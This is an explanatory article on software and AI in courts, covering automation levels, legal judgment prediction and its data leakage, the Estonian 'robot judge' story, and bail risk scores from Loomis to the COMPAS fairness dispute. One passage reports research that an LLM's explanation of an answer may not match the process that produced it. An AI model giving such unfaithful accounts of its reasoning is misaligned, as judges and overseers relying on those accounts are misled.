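# Automated tools in judicial decisions: the debate over robot judges and the oversight of legal AI

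## What judges decide and what the software does

Courts use software at almost every stage of a lawsuit. Programs transcribe hearings, search case law, estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and write first drafts of judgments. The term *judicial decision tool* covers any software used to inform, draft or make a judicial decision. A *robot judge* is software that decides a legal dispute with binding effect, with no human making the decision. People who write about these tools usually distinguish *assistance*, in which a human judge makes the final decision, from *replacement*, in which the software's output is the decision.

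Countries have adopted the tools at different speeds. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States. Brazilian courts, under strong central direction, are building their own systems for generating text. Chinese courts use software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. Courts in the United States have mostly run local pilots. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a California pilot in which litigants will not know whether the judge's new AI assistant is reviewing their case. These tools are not robot judges, an image that *Not a Robot Judge* (Giacalone, 2026) calls misleading because AI has so far mostly changed the work around the people who decide cases.

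### The steps of a judgment

For example, a builder retiles a bathroom and bills the homeowner €5,000. Under their written contract, payment is due 30 days after completion and the builder must work with reasonable care. The homeowner complains that the tiles are uneven and pays nothing, so the builder sues.

The judge has to find the facts, such as whether and when the builder finished and how uneven the tiles are. The evidence consists of the contract, photographs, text messages and the testimony of two people who remember the same conversation differently. The judge must decide which of them to believe, because no statute can settle that.

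The judge also has to choose the law and interpret it. Contract law applies, and perhaps a consumer-protection statute, as do the time limit for bringing a claim and earlier rulings on defective work. A word like "completion" needs interpreting because it might mean the day the builder laid the last tile or the day the homeowner accepted the job.

The next step is applying the law to the facts, which works differently for rules and standards. A *rule* fixes the result once the facts are known. For example, if the builder finished on 1 March and the homeowner had paid nothing by the end of the month, the money is overdue. A *standard*, such as "reasonable care", requires the decider to evaluate the facts, and two honest judges can disagree about the same two-millimetre ridge. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the American law professor D'Amato (1977) classed words like "reasonably"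 as mixed questions of law and fact. A court could leave these questions to a human fact-finder and type the answers into the computer, or it could let the computer answer them. D'Amato thought either approach could work, but leaving more of these questions to humans leaves less for the machine to decide.

The law sometimes lets the judge choose among several permissible outcomes, which lawyers call *discretion*. The judge may admit photographs that the homeowner filed a week late, or allow payment in instalments. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and decide whether to *appeal*, or ask a higher court to correct the decision. Appeal courts in many countries concentrate on errors of law and seldom reconsider which witness told the truth.

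A *hard case* is one in which competent lawyers disagree about the legally right answer. Unclear facts alone do not make a case hard. The builder's case would become hard if, for example, earlier judgments conflicted on whether a homeowner who starts using the bathroom has accepted the work. Legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does in a hard case. In D'Amato's summary, H.L.A. Hart thought that legal rules leave judges fairly wide discretion, while Ronald Dworkin looked for norms already within the law that would determine the result even then. The dispute matters in practice for software because a program can find the correct answer to a hard case only if there is one.

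These steps leave out much of a judge's working day. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil for over a decade, and colleagues describe an "invisible labor" of supervising staff, deciding which cases to hear when, and reading pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details. They accordingly sort the uses of AI into core judicial functions, court management and dealing with the public.

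### Degrees of automation

Software can enter the builder's case at several depths.

| Degree | What the software does with the unpaid invoice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Transcribes the hearing; checks that the builder has paid the court fee | The judge |
| Legal research | Finds statutes and past decisions on defective building work | The judge |
| Outcome prediction | Puts the builder's chance of winning at 70% | The judge, unless the parties settle |
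| Recommendation | Marks which legal requirements the claim meets and suggests granting it | The judge |
| Draft ruling | Writes a judgment for €4,200, with reasons | The judge, who adopts, edits or rejects it |
| Machine decision with human review | Issues a judgment that stands unless a person changes it | The software, subject to a human |
| Machine decision alone | Issues a judgment that no person can change | The software |

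The table covers software that courts use, but the parties use software too. Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that a freelancer recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees in an English court after an AI-powered law firm prepared the witness statements and trial bundles.

Legal research looks like the safest use after clerical work, and some US federal judges have said in survey responses that they already use AI for it. But research can become part of deciding a case. The European Commission has published examples of which court tools count as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. (The label brings extra duties, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists as applying from 2 December 2027.) A search engine that finds judgments by keyword is not high-risk, but a tool that analyses the facts of the case, picks the precedents and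 suggests how they apply is. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk, even though a wrong transcript could hurt someone. Summarising the key arguments from that transcript might be. A system that fills in templates to draft small-claims decisions or payment orders is high-risk with no exemption, because it is so close to the decision. Technical sophistication has little to do with the classification, since transcription is not high-risk even though modern speech recognition is more advanced than a template.

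Outcome prediction is often more useful to the parties than to the judge. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) collects imagined futures, including one in which a law firm enters a road-accident case into a tool trained on Illinois trial results and gets a 50/50 chance of success. The firm can use that estimate to decide whether to settle, but it doesn't show how the court should rule.

Software can give a recommendation to the person deciding a case, and the review of default judgments is one example. A court can enter a *default judgment* for the claimant when the defendant never answers the claim. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection suits, and the county court's staff receive up to 30,000 default requests a year, with about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026)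 audited 188 cases in which companies that buy old debts had won such judgments. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for defects such as an expired time limit. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have had to correct before judgment. The researchers' annotators, following written guidelines, needed 14 minutes a case.

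The team then built a "Default Assistant" with court attorneys and judges. It checks each file, which averages about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements, such as proof of who has owned the debt. Each recommendation comes with the passages or tables it relies on, and staff and judges still make the decision. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on average across the requirements and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on checks that required searching through documents. The students had more time than court staff do, so the study cannot show how carefully an attorney with four minutes would check the citations.

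Most official statements treat everything up to and including a draft ruling as assistance. Under Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The European Commission treats even software that generates an entire judgment, including the reasoning and the decision, as a system that assists the judge. On paper, a judge who signs the draft after ten seconds has received the same assistance as one who rewrites it. The American Arbitration Association's "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes also produces only a draft, despite its name, because a human arbitrator must approve the award.

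In a machine decision with human review, the software's ruling takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Most proposals for robot judges are of this type. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, for instance, the legal commentator David Lat writes that he would happily have let a "judge-bot" decide a traffic ticket, and he suggests a pilot scheme in which the parties consent and have a right of appeal to a human. Machine decisions that no person can review are hard to find outside fiction and thought experiments.

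### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind is the *expert system*, which lawyers and programmers built by hand in the 1970s and 1980s. They wrote legal provisions as "if A, then B" statements, and a part of the program called the inference engine chained these together to work out what followed. A group at Imperial College London encoded the British Nationality Act of 1981 this way, and another British project computed time limits for suing over hidden damage. The method works well for rules such as the builder's 30-day deadline. But the program has to stop for a person to judge "reasonable care", unless programmers have spelled out in advance every circumstance that counts as careless. Some tools in European courts still run on hand-written rules, and according to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) they may not even meet the legal definition of AI.

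*Statistical models* start from past cases. Nobody writes the legal rules down; the program looks for patterns that connect the features of a case with its result. D'Amato sketched an early version. A team of researchers would read every reported decision in a jurisdiction and enter the relevant facts of each, perhaps fifty, together with the winner. The computer would then fit an equation, which in its simplest form is

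score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x stands for a fact (1 if the builder finished the job, 0 if not). The computer sets the weights b so that the scores are as close as possible to the known results, where +1 is a win for the claimant and −1 a win for the defendant. For a new case, a score of 0.9 would mean that past decisions strongly favour the builder, and 0.02 that they are split almost evenly. D'Amato recognised that if the team entered irrelevant facts, the computer might find that people with names of a certain length tend to win, and score the next such person accordingly. Today's models are far larger and can take the text of a case as input, but they also learn whatever correlations exist in past cases.

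A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write documents. Older kinds of software needed someone to turn the dispute into a list of facts. An LLM can work directly from the contract, the messages and the homeowner's angry letter, and it can write something that reads like a judgment, including the reasons. However, Worledge and colleagues point to research showing that an LLM's explanation of an answer does not always match the process that produced it. They therefore built their assistant to pick out and verify quotations from the case file before it writes anything, so that a reader can check the evidence without trusting the explanation.

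### From Weizenbaum to the Estonian "robot judge"

The worry about computers as judges is about fifty years old, and it began with psychotherapy. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with such programs. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his argument about what people should not hand over to computers.

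*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions, even "correct" ones in some cases, but holds that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would decide on grounds that no human being should accept. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and read it as claiming, among other things, that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and said he saw no way to set an upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become. Better software therefore does not answer his objection, which still requires an explanation of what is wrong with a correct decision reached in an alien way.

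D'Amato made roughly that complaint the following year. He argued that Weizenbaum had called automated therapy unwise without showing that it did harm, and had ignored its price, when most people could not afford a human therapist and would otherwise have no therapy at all. D'Amato admitted that the argument does not fully apply to courts, where the parties do not pay the judge. He therefore looked for disputes on which litigants spend heavily for little public benefit, and chose preliminary questions such as which court should hear a case and which state's law governs it. The computer would decide these, and a higher court could re-examine any score between −0.05 and 0.05. He thought small claims were a poor place to begin because they usually depend on disputed facts, which no computer could establish. He also conceded that the machine would freeze the law as it stood, leaving legislatures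 and the highest court to change it. The whole proposal depends on his initial assumption, which he did not try to prove, that the law gives a determinate answer to every case.

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge for the disputes D'Amato had passed over. The story spread quickly. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer for a system to decide small claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. In 2022 the ministry published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, which called the *Wired* article misleading and stated that no such project, "or even an ambition", had existed in the Estonian public sector. The machine learning the ministry was developing was for transcribing hearings and removing names from published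 judgments.

The same statement describes a plan that is closer to the rumour than the headline suggests. Estonia has a simplified procedure for payment orders, used for debts that the debtor does not contest, which the ministry said made up around half of civil cases. Court officials ran it with software that already generated and sent all the documents, without signatures, and the ministry thought the procedure could become "autonomous or automatized in the future". The denial therefore covers a builder's claim when the client disputes the work, but if the client never replies, the builder might one day get a payment order that no person has looked at.

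Estonian courts have moved slowly since. The University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* described them in September 2025 as cautious about using AI in core judicial functions. University of Oxford researchers found that by March 2026 the courts still used it mainly for transcription and translation, with some growth in decision support, while a national plan running to 2030 foresees extensive automation. Payment orders remain the obvious candidate, with 31,120 in 2025 according to Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry. But handling them is less mechanical than it looks. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports a dispute over applications that, according to the courts, revealed illegally issued loans. The borrowers' silence did not make those debts valid, and the same was true in the defective Los Angeles cases.

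## Predicting a judgment and giving one

Researchers have used statistics to forecast court decisions since the 1950s. *Legal judgment prediction* means training a model on past cases to forecast the outcome of a case from its text. The builder with the unpaid €5,000 invoice would like such a forecast before paying a court fee, and so would the homeowner. People may also infer that a program that can predict what judges will decide could perhaps decide the cases itself. Whether that follows depends partly on how well the programs predict, which is harder to establish than the headline figures suggest.

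### How a prediction model works

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) describes an early, simple model. The court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The team collected 584 of the court's cases, on inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life, and labelled each one +1 if the court had found a violation and −1 if it had not.

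They then had to remove the ruling from each judgment so that the model's input didn't include the outcome it was meant to predict. A program could do this because the court's judgments have fixed sections for the procedure, the facts, the legal arguments and the ruling. The team turned the remaining text into numbers by counting how often the 2,000 most common phrases of one to four words appeared in each case. They also grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics".

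Training fits the same kind of equation as D'Amato's, but with phrases and topics in place of facts, so nobody has to read the cases and list the facts that matter. The team split the cases into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. The best version was right 79% of the time on average.

An accuracy figure like that means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. If 80 of every 100 cases end in a violation, a model that always predicts "violation" is 80% accurate without using the case file, but it is wrong about every case the state won. Aletras and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so that guessing would be 50% accurate.

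Other researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "violation" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real violations that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For violations, a model that always predicts a violation has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For non-violations its F1 is 0, because it never predicts one. The average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.44, which reflects the model's failure on non-violations.

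Real models can have the same weakness. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) tested how well models predict which Convention rights an applicant will win or lose on. A standard model scored 0.75 on wins and 0.10 on losses, slightly below random guessing at 0.11. Part of the difficulty was that the model also had to work out which rights the applicant had invoked. A redesigned model that predicted the claims first raised the score on losses, but only to 0.24. The gap persisted for two rights with more losses than wins in the training data, so a shortage of examples does not seem to explain it. The researchers suspect that winning cases resemble earlier winning cases, whereas applicants often lose because a judge finds something that sets their case apart.

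One of the researchers' examples concerns religious parents in Germany who caned their children and complained when the state placed the children in foster care. The court found no violation. The standard models got the case wrong, although the researchers thought a human lawyer would easily have distinguished it from a superficially similar case that the applicant won.

People have been forecasting US Supreme Court decisions for longer. For the 2002 term, a research team compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts on every pending case. The model used a few publicly observable features, while the experts could draw on the detailed facts and the justices' earlier writing. The model got 75% of outcomes right and the experts 59%, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot,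 2020) quotes the results of a later model that covered 1816 to 2015 and used only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted about 70.2% of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes, but over the last century of that period it beat a well-chosen simple guessing rule by only nearly 5%.

### Who wrote the facts

The Supreme Court models made forecasts, but most models that work from text have used facts that the court wrote up after deciding. A judge who has concluded that the police acted reasonably will probably mention the warnings they gave, and may leave out details that no longer matter. Information about the answer can then slip into the model's input, a problem known in machine learning as *leakage*. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but replied that the European court mostly relies on facts established by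 national courts and that the parties seldom dispute its summary. But *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) points out that the court sometimes highlights particular facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or departs from it.

Some studies had a more basic problem, because the text they used to predict the verdict already contained it. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, report on a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, say that even the 2016 model's training data still included passages in which the court referred to the outcome.

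Medvedeva and colleagues also ran the most direct test of leakage. When the European court takes up an application, it often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and some questions, usually years before the judgment. The team therefore trained and tested models twice on the same cases, once with the early summary and once with the facts from the final judgment. The table gives the macro F1 scores of one of their three models, a neural network called H-BERT.

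| Year of judgment | Facts from the final judgment | Summary written before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The researchers looked for an explanation of the odd result for 2020 but found none. In the other years, the model lost much of its apparent skill when it used the early documents. For 2019, it was right 65% of the time on the early summaries, while always predicting a violation would have been right 58% of the time. Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because the early summaries give only the applicant's side and lack facts that the government supplied later and the judges considered.

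Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure leakage in the judgments themselves, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their best interpretable model used 5,000 three-word phrases, 200 of which they marked as giveaways, such as "claimant failed to". A model that used only those 200 reached a macro F1 of 0.561, compared with 0.623 for all 5,000. Law PhD students who predicted outcomes from the same short summaries scored about 0.51.

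When the team removed the giveaways and retrained the model, it still scored 0.616. They conclude that models use leaked hints but can manage without them. That follows only if they found most of the hints, which is uncertain. An LLM picked the 200 phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with it on only 53%. The other 4,800 phrases may well include more hints.

The wording of a case can hint at its outcome even without any telltale phrase. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a test of how far tone and framing alone reveal who won. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is chance. Scores were between 0.66 and 0.72 for findings that judges wrote after a trial, and between 0.54 and 0.57 for complaints that claimants wrote at the start.

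Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that models can be biased toward guilt in criminal cases because they learn mostly from the prosecution's version of events, in datasets where nearly every defendant is guilty. Jeong and Lee assembled 3,412 real South Korean judgments, 62% of them acquittals. An earlier model, trained partly on invented innocent defendants, predicted that 82.93% of the acquitted defendants were guilty.

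The proposed remedy has one LLM act as both judge and defence lawyer. As judge, it makes a provisional finding on whether the act fits the definition of the crime. It then looks for reasonable doubt as defence lawyer and decides again as judge. It repeats these steps for justifications such as self-defence and for personal responsibility. With the small open model Qwen 2.5, adding the lawyer cut the share of acquitted defendants found guilty from 84.49% to 16.69%, but raised the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 9.99% to 31.29%. The effect varied a great deal between models. It was slight with GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama 3.1 convicted more of the acquitted defendants with the lawyer than without. All of these models are far behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the trade-off between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

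Because of this trade-off, the more accurate machine judge may also convict more innocent people. If 950 of 1,000 defendants were guilty, then at the Korean error rates Qwen without the lawyer would convict 42 innocent people and acquit 95 guilty ones, for an accuracy of 86%. With the lawyer, it would convict 8 innocent people and acquit 297 guilty ones, and its accuracy would fall to 69%. A legal system that presumes innocence might still prefer the version with the lawyer. How many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent person is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by measuring how well a model matches past verdicts.

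### Right answers and good reasons

A judge also has to give reasons, and newer models can write them. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested whether better reasons go with better predictions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from 30 recent European cases on freedom of expression. In such cases, the court examines whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt left the method to the model, another spelled out these four steps, and a third had the model derive them from the court's guide.

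Three senior law students rated the answers on 22 of the cases, comparing each step with the court's reasoning on a scale up to 5. The prompt that spelled out the steps raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve accuracy, which ranged from 77% to 82% across the prompts. Always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. Across 60 rated answers, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between the quality of the reasoning and whether the prediction was correct. The average rating was 4.27 for answers with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones.

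This is weak evidence that reasoning and prediction are unrelated in general. Only about five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest link. It does show that a model's predictions can be fairly accurate even when its reasoning misses the point. In a Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted the restriction because staff could not reasonably check large volumes of loose paper. The model's reasoning missed this practical consideration. The model also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness, which would have settled the case, but it continued to the next step as if the question were still open.

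A starker example is the 2002 contest to predict Supreme Court decisions, in which a model with no access to the parties' legal arguments beat people who had studied them. The model predicted well, but a losing party could not have learned from it what the law required.

### Holmes and Hart

This should not matter under one view of law. In an 1897 lecture, "The Path of the Law", the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students to look at the law as would a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If that is all law is, perfect predictions of court decisions would be a complete account of the law.

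Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this describes the position of a lawyer's client and leaves out that of the judge. A judge who asks what the law requires cannot be predicting their own decision, because there is nothing to predict until they have made up their mind. The judge uses the rule to guide and justify the ruling. Eliot quotes a fanciful example in which a lawyer's investigators discover that the judge rules for plaintiffs 84% of the time after breakfast at McDonald's. The lawyer argues that the judge, who ate there this morning, must therefore rule for the plaintiff. The statistic might be excellent evidence for someone betting on the outcome, but it gives the judge no reason to rule either way.

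Turning a model's forecasts into rulings can also change how often each side wins. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the builder a 70% chance in each of 100 similar disputes. Human judges would find for the homeowner in about 30 of them, but a court that always ruled for the likelier winner would find for the builder in all 100.

Judges do sometimes predict other judges. A US federal court applying unsettled state law tries to work out what the state's highest court would hold, and a trial judge may reasonably consider what would survive an appeal. But the highest court has no higher court to predict, so it must decide the question some other way. Hart's argument shows that a program's success at predicting judges does not establish that it could judge. Opponents of robot judges cannot use the same argument against a program that applies the legal rules themselves, such as an expert system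 that counts 30 days from completion, because that program does not forecast anyone's behaviour.

Valvoda and colleagues raise a different objection and conclude that a machine should not replace a judge. They argue that judges can "shift the truth" and that the validity of a decision rests on the judge's good intentions. A doctor, by contrast, cannot change whether a tumour is there, so a machine can compete with a doctor at finding it. Their argument seems too strong as a claim about all cases. If the builder's invoice fell due on 31 March and the judge miscounts the days, the judge has made a mistake, and an appeal court can say so. Hart compared judges to the official scorer in a game, whose ruling is final even though the scoring rule exists apart from it and the scorer can misapply it.

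The claim is more plausible in hard cases, where the judge may be partly making the law. Either way, accuracy at prediction is the wrong test of a judge. A model that matches the judges also reproduces their errors if a case has a right answer, and if it has none, the match only shows what people with the authority to decide happened to choose. Several researchers who build or study these models also separate predicting judgments from making them. Medvedeva and colleagues oppose using their own models for decisions in court, and Kapoor and colleagues think prediction systems should not even make final recommendations to a judge, though such systems might help lawyers spot common errors in their briefs.

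### When forecasts reach the courtroom

A forecast of a judgment can change the judgment. If a busy judge sees that the builder has a 70% chance of winning and rules for the builder partly for that reason, the ruling is added to the next model's data, and that model gives builders a higher chance of winning. The model's measured accuracy also rises, even if the first forecast was wrong. Eliot mentions this worry about self-fulfilling prediction but gives no measured instance of it in a court.

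The parties can produce a similar effect even if no judge looks at the tool. People with poor forecasts settle or give up, so no court rules on their claims, and the model's training data never shows that some of them would have won. Claims that would require a court to change its mind are especially likely to get poor forecasts, because similar claims lost in the past. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, warns that lawyers who rely on JURI SAYS, an online tool that forecasts pending European human rights cases, may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits.

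Article 33 of France's justice reform act of March 2019 forbids reusing the identity of judges or court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. Forecasting the outcome of a case and comparing courts remain legal, provided that the analysis does not single out named judges. France's Constitutional Council upheld the provision that same month, reasoning that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could put pressure on judges or help litigants shop for a favourable court.

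Critics answer that judges exercise public power and that the public should be able to see whether two of them treat similar people differently. Medvedeva and colleagues list finding inconsistency and bias as a possible use of prediction research, and bias in an individual judge is hard to show without comparing that judge with others. The ban may also favour large law firms, whose lawyers have formed their own impressions of which local judges are lenient from experience. A homeowner defending a single claim lacks this knowledge, and French law now prevents companies from selling it to them.

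## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Judges in many parts of the United States see one when they set bail or pass sentence. The score forecasts the defendant's behavior, whereas legal judgment prediction forecasts the court's decision. Hart's point that judges cannot reach a decision by predicting it does not apply here, because a judge who sets bail has to consider how the defendant is likely to behave, with or without software.

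Researchers can also compare the forecast with what the person later did, but only roughly. Court records show arrests and charges, which miss undetected crimes and include some innocent people. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### How the scores are built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool used in dozens of US jurisdictions, uses nine facts about a defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists them: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The list does not include race or gender. *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), from the tool's developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reports that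 researchers picked these nine as the best predictors in 1.5 million past cases. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* gives the number of cases as about 750,000.

Each fact has a weight calculated from past data. Suppose a recent missed court date adds two points and a pending charge adds one. A defendant with both has three points. If 30% of earlier defendants with three points missed court, the new defendant's estimated risk of missing court is also 30%.

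The PSA gives defendants a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate these by hand or merge them into one number, and requires every report to show all nine inputs. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or *cash bail*, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out. The cut-offs in that table reflect local values, because statistics can show how often people with a 4 are arrested again but not whether that rate justifies demanding money.

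COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and Northpointe keeps the calculations secret. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The extra questions in COMPAS may not add much accuracy. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the scores ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A Wisconsin judge, Shirley Abrahamson, has cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS.

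### *State v. Loomis*

Abrahamson was writing in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin case about the use of COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report prepared for sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three kinds of risk the tool measured. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

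Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy while the formula was secret, it was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his earlier arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes. The judge had also considered other factors specific to him. And using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women.

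The reply about secrecy is the weakest of these, because Loomis could check whether the report gave the right number of arrests but not whether the formula gave them too much weight.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should add five warnings:

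- The developer has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
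- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply consistently. The court allows judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison. But if two offenders differ only in their scores and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the other goes to prison because of a high score, which the court forbids.

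The court's reason for keeping risk scores out of decisions about sentence length is more convincing. A sentence is partly punishment for a past act, and the risk of future crime does not make that act worse. Young defendants, for example, tend to get higher risk scores, yet many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after allowing for prior crimes and other factors.

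Two judges agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that a court may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Abrahamson complained that her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked, received few answers, and still refused a brief that Northpointe had offered to file. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Supreme Court accepted this, although a judge may not know how much a score influenced a decision.

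### Two meanings of a fair score

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending and checked whether each person was charged with a new crime within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
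| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe cited the last row in reply, arguing that a medium or high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals saw it very differently.

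*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data behind these figures had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, but has little effect on the error rates in the second and third rows, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A simpler example shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people reoffend in the first group and 200 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

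| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same accuracy it also has more false alarms, spread among fewer non-reoffenders.

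Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

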